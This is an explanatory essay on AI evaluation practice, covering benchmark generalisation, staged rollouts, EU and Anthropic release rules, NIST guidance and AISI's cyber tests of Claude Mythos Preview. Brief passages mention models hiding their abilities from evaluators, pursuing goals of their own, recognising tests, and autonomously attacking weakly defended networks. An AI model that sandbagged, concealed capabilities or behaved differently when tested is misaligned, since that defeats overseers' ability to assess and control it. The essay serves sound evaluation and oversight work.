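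Kaur applies similar reasoning to release decisions. A developer should release a model only if the probability that it is unsafe, multiplied by the loss from releasing an unsafe model, is no greater than the probability that it is safe, multiplied by the loss from needless delay. If an unsafe release causes 100 times the loss of a needless delay, the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1 to 100. A developer who starts from even odds needs test results that shift them a hundredfold. To favour half the elevated rate over the full rate that strongly, the developer would need 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

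Kaur's test needs so many trials partly because its two hypotheses are so close together. If the acceptable rate were practically zero, about half as many trials would be enough. Either way, a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. For very rare catastrophes, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

### Four conditions that make one evaluation enough

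One evaluation is most likely to be enough when it closely matches how the system will be used. The company that sorts invoices with one locked instruction can run its finished system on a random sample of last month's invoices. This test is nearly the same as the work the product will do, so the company has very little to extrapolate.

The margin should also be larger than any plausible interaction. Suppose a change of prompt typically shifts a model's score by 3 points relative to other models, a change of language by 5 and a change of token budget by 6. If the clinics' exam differs from the service in all three, the lead of one model over another has a typical error of

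√(2 × (3² + 5² + 6²)) ≈ 12 points.

A's lead on the exam would have to be about 23 points to be safe from differences in prompt, language and token budget. With a lead of 4 points and no other information, A has about a 63% chance of being ahead in the service. If the exam used the same language and token budget as the service, only the prompt would differ, and a lead of about 8 points would be enough. These figures are invented, but the clinics could get rough values from published tests.

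The third condition is low stakes. A company that needs a model to suggest titles for internal meeting notes can choose the one that scores highest on almost any writing test. If the titles are dull, someone will complain and the company can try another model.

The last condition is that staff can detect the problem through monitoring and roll the model back quickly. Monitoring can be slow. By the rule of three, staff must read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that happens once in 1,000. If the clinics' service has 10,000 conversations a month and staff read 100 a day, that takes a month, during which about ten patients get the bad advice. OpenAI could withdraw its update within days largely because the sycophancy was obvious. An occasional wrong dose in Swahili could go unnoticed for much longer.

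A product doesn't always need all four. A weak test is enough when the stakes are low and rollback is easy, because ordinary use will soon provide better evidence. When a single failure could be fatal, a close match to real use and a large margin aren't enough, since even 3,000 perfectly realistic trials can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000.

### The case for acting on a single score

A benchmark takes hours, but a clinical trial can take years. The Oxford trial of medical advice tested models from 2024, and developers had released several newer generations by the time its results appeared in 2026. A buyer who insists on a trial of the exact model may never be able to buy a current one. Waiting for a trial also means that people go without whatever benefit the product would have brought. If the clinics must choose between A and B today, a 63% chance of being right is better than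 choosing at random.

These are good arguments for buying the higher-scoring model when both are acceptable, but they don't help show that either is. Claims about the harm of delay also need separate evidence. The models helped so little in the Oxford trial and the Kano study that a few months' delay would have done patients little harm, though delaying newer models could do more.

Raman and colleagues answer the objection that further testing is too expensive. They argue that a few samples from the intended setting are enough to check many assumptions, and that an assumption that holds makes later testing simpler. A few dozen real conversations would certainly show the clinics whether patients' messages read like exam questions. But a sample that small wouldn't reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations, and could easily miss a moderate difference between the test and real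 use.

### Staged evaluation and limited releases

Between acting on one score and waiting for a full trial, there is the option of testing in stages. The procedure that Raman and colleagues propose for healthcare has five:

1. Run a benchmark, then list how its conditions differ from those of the planned service.
2. Collect data on the differences that conversations can reveal, such as how patients phrase their questions.
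3. Measure how much performance falls under the realistic conditions, and improve the model or the test until the fall is small.
4. Rank the remaining assumptions about what people do with the advice, using existing research and expert judgement.
5. Test the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials.

A team can stop early if a stage turns up a serious problem, which saves the cost of a trial. It can also change the product so that an assumption holds. For example, the service could send a reminder if patients forget the advice to see a doctor. Raman and colleagues worked through the procedure on a finished trial, so nobody yet knows whether using it before a trial would lead to better decisions.

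*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a similar path from the base model to the finished product. The path often ends with a silent shadow trial, a clinical pilot or a staged rollout. In a shadow trial, the system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. The trial closely resembles real use and a failure harms no one, but staff learn nothing about how patients would respond.

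A staged rollout limits the damage while evidence accumulates. Suppose each stage has ten times as many uses as the one before. After n uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so the next 10n uses should produce no more than about 30 failures on average. The clinics could tolerate 30 clumsy replies but not 30 missed emergencies, so clinicians would need to read replies before patients see them until the bound is much lower. The calculation assumes that later users resemble early ones, which is doubtful if the first users are volunteers who write fluent English.

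### Release rules for frontier models

For the most advanced models, developers have agreed to rules that require much more than a benchmark. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of models with "systemic risk", which means large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or major cyber-attacks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the code's publication date as 10 July 2025 and lists no later version.

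The code's safety rules, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allow a developer to release a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. Test results are one input to that decision, but the developer must also gather information from outside the model (such as records of past incidents), work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release.

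Several provisions address the gaps between a test and real use. Evaluators must match the skills of the relevant attackers and give the model the scaffold and tools it is expected to have. They must also try to prevent the model from hiding its abilities. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The developer sets measurable risk tiers in advance and adds a safety margin, partly because tests may not reveal everything the model can do. It must also state the conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold, and update its report if, for example, the model gets new tools or a larger inference budget.

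A developer can skip some of these requirements, including the outside evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has already been through the process. Benchmark scores carry much more weight here, because the new model must score no higher than the old one on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The comparison is sensible, since a model that can do less is usually less dangerous. But the last condition covers only differences the developer knows about, so a difference that nobody has looked for won't stop the exemption.

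The code leaves the tiers and the size of the safety margin to each developer, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same results. Enforcement has only just begun. The EU's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an open letter described in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), civil society groups object that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results itself.

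Companies have their own frameworks too. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company substantially revised the policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and includes regular risk reports and rules for outside reviews of them (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

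Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how little of such a case can rest on one test. Its argument about the risk that a model pursues goals of its own in high-stakes settings is built from eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment. If a conclusion needed eight independent claims to be true, each with a probability of 95%, the chance that all of them were true would be only 66%. Anthropic's argument is stronger than that, because some claims are backups for others. But a shared error could weaken several claims at once, and the report lists one possible error, which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

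A developer can also hold back models without waiting for a failed test. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company did so to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

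## How evaluators should state what a result covers

The people who approve a release or sign a contract often haven't run the tests, so they can judge whether a score applies to their product only if the evaluation report gives the test conditions. A scope statement is the part of the report that states which claims the result supports, under which conditions, and which claims it doesn't support.

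### What a scope statement contains

The evaluator knows the test and the deployer knows the use, so each can supply only part of what the decision needs.

| Item | What to state | Who can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality measured | A definition that makes clear what counts as success and what it leaves out | Evaluator |
| Items and prompts | Source, type and number of questions; wording and number of prompts; runs per question | Evaluator for the test, deployer for what users will write |
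| Languages | Each language tested, and whether the questions are translations | Evaluator for the test, deployer for the users |
| Token budget | The limit, which tokens count towards it, and how unfinished answers score | Evaluator for the test, deployer for the product |
| Model version and scaffold | Exact version and test date; system prompt, tools and reasoning setting | Developer for the version, evaluator for the test scaffold, deployer for the product's |
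| Scoring | Answer key, human raters or judge model, and how often the scoring is wrong | Evaluator |
| Uncertainty | An interval, and the sources of variation it includes | Evaluator, but only for conditions that varied in the test |
| Claim supported | One sentence, either absolute or comparative | Evaluator |
| Nearest claims not supported | The claims that readers are most likely to infer by mistake | Evaluator for the common ones, deployer for those about its own product |

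The last row could be endless, since an English medical exam also doesn't show that A can write poetry. An evaluator can keep it short by changing one condition of the supported claim at a time and listing only the changes that readers might make without noticing. For example, the evaluator might change English to Thai, or "picks the right option" to "gives good advice".

A reported margin of error can easily mislead. If a test used only one prompt, the interval leaves out the effect of other prompts, even when it is calculated with the mixed models that NIST recommends. A reader who sees "88%, plus or minus 3" will probably assume that the margin includes every source of uncertainty.

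### What the official guidance asks for

NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers much of this table. The guide has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It contains nine practices, the last of which is "Report Qualified Claims", according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026).

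The guide still appears to be a draft. NIST released it in January 2026, and a document that an international network of government AI institutes completed in July still cites the initial version. NIST has since published drafts on other subjects. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from August, is about assessing a system's real-world impact, which is closer to the deployer's half of the table. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comments until 22 February. Uplift is how much a system improves what people can do.

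The AI 800-2 draft tells evaluators to decide what they want to find out before they choose a benchmark. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's observation that high-stakes assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. For the clinics, an average over 300 replies and the most dangerous of those replies are different results, so a scope statement has to specify which one it concerns. The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as the prompt format.

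*Best Practice* is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. It is the network's first such guide, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It builds on the NIST draft but is for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models.

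The network tells evaluators to start with the reason for the evaluation, then define what they are measuring, state which aspects they have left out, and measure any sub-components separately. One reason to define the quality in advance is to limit later claims about the result. For example, an evaluator who has written that a test measures whether a model "picks the correct option on English exam questions" will find it harder to claim that the model "understands medicine".

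The guide also distinguishes using the same scoring for every model from using the same prompts. Evaluators should score all answers the same way, but they may vary the prompts if they want to learn what each model can do at its best. The choice of prompts affects which claim the result supports. The finding that A beats B when each has its own best prompt is useful to a company that will tune its prompts. It could be true even if A doesn't beat B when both have the same prompt, and vice versa.

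The guide does not cover how to interpret results, or how to test agents, safeguards and human uplift. An evaluator who follows it will record the conditions well but get little help with the last two rows of the table. The NIST draft also includes a practice on qualified claims. The Box Commons, an organisation that works on the behavioural safety of AI agents, objects that this practice is written for technical readers, although insurers and regulators increasingly use the results too. It also wants guidance on when to repeat an evaluation. A scope statement could partly meet that request by listing the changes that would outdate it, such as a new model version or system prompt.

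### Reliability and civil rights in the comments on the NIST draft

The Princeton University researchers wanted NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. They define reliability as whether a model behaves the same way each time, still works after small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe failures. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable.

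Accuracy can hide the first of these. Suppose two models both score 90%. One always fails on the same tenth of the questions, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing any given question. The first model answers 90% of the questions correctly in all five of five runs, and the second only 59%. The clinics could send the first model's known problem questions to a nurse, but they wouldn't know which of the second model's answers to check. The researchers therefore recommend running each task several times and reporting how much its results vary.

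They also want claims to specify whether the product will act alone or assist a person, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for a system nobody checks. This is sensible, but the claim that a person will check the output also needs evidence. The health workers in Kano, for example, were only slightly better than chance at picking out the model's useful advice.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-society groups were more concerned with what evaluators choose to measure. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how the organisation used the draft to test for racial bias in language models that recommend homes to buyers. NFHA concluded that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, when evaluators define what they are measuring and why. An otherwise careful evaluation can miss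 discrimination if detecting it isn't part of the objective.

The groups ask for separate results for each legally protected group in areas such as housing, lending and healthcare. One overall score can hide that a model serves some people badly. But splitting the results leaves fewer questions for each group. A score of 88% has a margin of error of about 3 points on 500 questions and about 9 points on 50. An evaluator reporting on ten groups needs either to use many more questions or to say in the scope statement how little the smaller comparisons show.

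In NFHA's trial, staff read the raw data and found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. They also worried that the company behind a judge model could withdraw it, which would break the evaluation. If that happened, a statement that says only "a language model graded the answers" would describe a test that nobody could repeat.

### Letting the deployer fill in half the form

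Raman and colleagues propose a form called a BenchmarkCard, which divides the work between the two parties. The benchmark's designers answer factual questions about it once. Each deployer then adds a column headed "Holds at deployment?" for its own product. This is a shortened version of their example, based on the Oxford trial of medical advice:

| Question | Designers' answer | Holds at deployment? |
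|---|---|---|
| Who created the examples? | Seven physicians | No, patients write their own queries |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partially, as patients may leave things out or get them wrong |
| One turn or several? | One | No, conversations have several turns |
| Is the model's output the final decision? | Yes | No, the user decides |
| Which outcome counts? | The correct diagnosis or treatment | No, the result also depends on what users do |

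The designers don't need to foresee any particular use, and the deployer doesn't need to guess how the benchmark works. If several benchmarks are available, the deployer can choose the one with the fewest mismatches. If all of them match badly, the deployer can easily see that from the forms before anyone relies on a score.

But the second column doesn't show how much each mismatch matters. In the Oxford trial, patients' own queries and multi-turn conversations lowered accuracy by different amounts, but the column marks both "no". A deployer filling it in before launch would have to judge which failed assumption to test first. And because the form describes a benchmark rather than a particular model's result, it has no natural place for the model version or the uncertainty of the score.

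Vishwarupe and colleagues approach the same problem by labelling the evidence. They distinguish four levels, and ask evaluators to state the level at which they collected their evidence:

- **Model level:** properties that come from training.
- **Response level:** the quality of outputs to fixed inputs, which is what most benchmarks score.
- **Interaction level:** how the model behaves over a conversation, for example whether it asks for missing details.
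- **Deployment level:** how the whole system works within an organisation's rules and oversight.

The clinics' exam is response-level evidence, while "A will be safer for our patients" is a deployment-level claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a six-row reporting template that replaces the single score with a profile of several results and shows the gap between the evidence and the claim.

The labels are quick to apply and hard to misunderstand, so they make a good first line for a scope statement, but they are too coarse to replace the rest of it. An English exam and a Thai exam are both response-level evidence, so a deployer who checked only the level would see no difference between them. A full scope statement needs to cover both how the test differs from its intended use and whether the test was run properly. BenchmarkCards and the four levels deal mainly with the first, while the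 NIST draft and the network's guide deal mainly with the second.

### AISI's statement on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyber-attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* contains a good example of a scope statement, although it doesn't use the term.

The model was the first to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI gave it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, so the result is a lower bound on what it can do.

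AISI concluded that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has access to the network. It then named the nearest claim the result doesn't support, that the model could attack well-defended systems. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" what would happen against real defences.

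The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which concerns operational technology, the computer systems that run industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck on the simulation's ordinary IT sections, so the failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking operational technology.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's finding that this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version may not have had this ability, since the model had changed, but anyone who had treated the April failure as reassurance about Mythos Preview would have been wrong within weeks. Both versions had the same name, so readers can't tell which one a report covers if it gives only the name.

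AISI's statement also has gaps. It gives no interval around the 3 successes in 10, which are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts, the improvement from 3 could easily be chance. The post also gives little detail about the scaffold. These gaps hardly affect AISI's main claim, because a single success is enough to show that an attack is possible, but they matter a lot for estimating how often it works.

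### The clinics' exam as a bounded claim

A vendor might present the clinics' evidence as a bare ranking:

> Model A beats model B on medicine, 88% to 84%.

A scope statement for the same result could read as follows, with invented details where the example has none:

> Model A (version of 3 November) correctly answered 88% of 500 English multiple-choice questions from a medical exam, and model B (version of 12 October) correctly answered 84%. Both models answered each question once, with the same prompt, no tools and up to 8,000 tokens. Software compared each answer with the official key. The 95% interval for A's lead is 0.5 to 7.5 points, which accounts for variation from choosing different but similar questions, but not from changing the prompt or repeating the run. The result supports the claim that A is more accurate than B on such questions under these settings. It does not support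 claims that A leads in other languages or with short replies, that A gives patients better advice, or that either model is safe to use without supervision.

The longer version makes A look less impressive, but it doesn't withdraw anything that the exam showed. It also gives the clinics enough information to add their own half:

| Condition on the exam | Does it hold in the chat service? | Test still needed |
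|---|---|---|
| Tidy exam questions | No, patients write their own messages | Both models on many patient-like messages |
| English | Only for some patients | Messages in Thai and Swahili that local clinicians write and mark |
| 8,000 tokens and no system prompt | No, replies must be short | Both models with the service's prompt and limit |
| Every error counts equally | No, some errors are dangerous | A separate count of dangerous replies |
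| The model's answer is final | No, the patient decides what to do | A supervised pilot, compared with the nurses' phone line |

The clinics can combine the first four tests by running patient-like messages in all three languages through both models with the service's own settings. This is better than changing one condition at a time, because a short limit may do more harm in Thai than in English. Before they start, the clinics should write down which results would change their choice. For example, they might switch to B if it gives fewer dangerous replies, and launch neither model if both tell patients with emergencies to stay at home.

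### How often reports leave this information out

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to list what a report should contain. They then collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and built software to check them against part of that list.

| What they checked | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
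| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Basic settings filled in when a developer and an outside party both reported | 0.0% by developers, 16.6% by outside parties |

The settings include the temperature, token limit and prompt template, so a buyer usually can't tell from these records whether a test resembled the planned product. The first figure may overstate the problem, because it counts a result that lacks one setting the same as a result that lacks all of them. The software also relies on existing databases, so it may count a setting as missing if the developer published it in a long PDF and nobody copied it into a database. But a buyer who compares models through leaderboards would have the same difficulty finding it.

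Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs have results from more than one organisation. Where Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from different organisations, the scores in 51.9% of the groups differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Unless evaluators report their settings, readers can't tell whether such a difference comes from the token budget, the prompt or a mistake.

Even the name of a benchmark can be ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a report that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The figure comes from one part of MATH-500, a particular version of the benchmark, as run by Artificial Analysis. Reuel and colleagues' system records these details for every score, so that readers don't compare it with a result from a different part of the test.

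### Objections to scope statements

**Caveats turn into boilerplate.** Readers soon learn to skip "results may not generalise" because it is true of every test. A useful caveat is specific enough that it wouldn't make sense in another report. AISI's remark that the model got stuck on the IT sections applies to one model on one simulation, and helps readers decide what to test next. Evaluators can also give a reason for the caveat, so that readers can tell when it no longer applies. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has cautioned against overinterpreting early results from its new testing programme, AITE, because the first version has few datasets and tasks, though NIST plans to add more.

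**Headlines leave out the limits even when evaluators state them.** After AISI's April result, The Decoder emphasised the model's success in its headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, while the journalist Quinn began by saying it was still unclear how dangerous the model was. Both were accurate, but they would leave readers with different impressions. AISI had two cyberattack simulations, and in May The Decoder reported in the headline of *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* that the model had cleared "all" of them.

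Evaluators can't control how others report a result, but they can put the most important limit in the main claim instead of in a later paragraph. AISI included "weakly defended" in its central finding, and the phrase remained in the April headline. One headline is weak evidence that this usually works, but trying it takes no extra effort.

The network acknowledges that third-party evaluators often have limited resources, but stating a limit takes much less work than removing it. An evaluator can write "not tested in Thai" in a moment, but would need translators and clinicians to test in Thai. The evaluator already had to choose the token budget, prompt and model to run the test, so software can copy most of these settings into the report.

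Long forms are a burden to fill in, and Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have seldom adopted them. Their system fills in what it can from existing records and accepts incomplete entries. It can't predict which related claims readers will get wrong, so evaluators still have to write that part.

Vendors have no reason to volunteer the limits of their results. A vendor that leads on an English exam, for example, gains nothing by pointing out that it never tested Thai. The 0.0% figure suggests that developers disclose very little voluntarily. Vendors can legitimately withhold test questions, because published questions can leak into training data. But they can still state the number, source and type of questions, and the token limit, without revealing the questions themselves.

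Regulation covers only part of the market. The network notes that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity and reproducibility, but that requirement applies only to the most advanced models. Raman and colleagues suggest that conferences make BenchmarkCards a condition of submission, which would reach benchmark designers but not those who sell models.

Buyers can therefore do more than anyone else to change vendors' incentives. The clinics could send both vendors the same list of conditions and treat any left blank as untested. If enough buyers did this, a vendor with good Thai results would have a reason to publish them, and buyers would then suspect that rivals who published none had done badly. This works only if buyers notice the blanks. A large vendor may also not answer a small network of clinics, which would then have to run the Thai test itself.
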